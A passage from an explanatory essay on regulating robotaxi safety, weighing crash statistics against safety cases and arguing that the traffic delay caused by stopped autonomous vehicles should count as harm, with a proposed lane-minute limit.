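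However, a comparison based on crashes leaves out delay. It also takes many millions of miles to produce firm results, so it is of little help in judging a new fleet or software released last week.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers can make one before those miles are driven, because it can include tests, simulations and plans for rare events that have not yet happened on the road. California now requires one before a company can start a commercial service, and the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it.

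The weakness, as Koopman and Widen point out, is that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, gives the company that writes the safety case wide latitude to define "safe". The standard counts damage to property and the environment as losses, as well as injury, but it doesn't obviously include delay. California's rule refers to an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". "Exacerbating injury" could cover a patient in a delayed ambulance, but it would not cover 140 people stuck on a tram.

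Koopman and Widen would count the harm that a cautious car shifts onto others. They also would not let a good average safety record excuse a pattern of dangerous behaviour or repeated breaches of road rules. NHTSA already works partly this way. It looks for such patterns when it can trace them to a defect, and historically it hasn't considered whether the vehicle reduces harm overall. Waymo therefore had to recall its cars for passing school buses, even though they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

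Their approach has gaps too. They acknowledge that human drivers make all the mistakes they describe, and that none of the fire department's reports definitively showed harm to a person. They also don't say how many hours of blocked road would be acceptable to prevent one injury. Nobody has measured how many lane-minutes human drivers block per 1,000 miles by double-parking or breaking down, so we don't know whether robotaxis are worse. Cities could find out by measuring both the same way.

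Koopman and Widen have the better argument on the narrower question of how a fleet stops, because a test that ignores the harm from stopping can't show whether that harm is excessive. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 suggests one way to combine the approaches. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, who rarely cause crashes and don't block tram tracks for seven minutes. California could do something similar by requiring each safety case to include a limit on lane-minutes per 1,000 miles, with a stricter limit for tram tracks and the streets outside fire stations.
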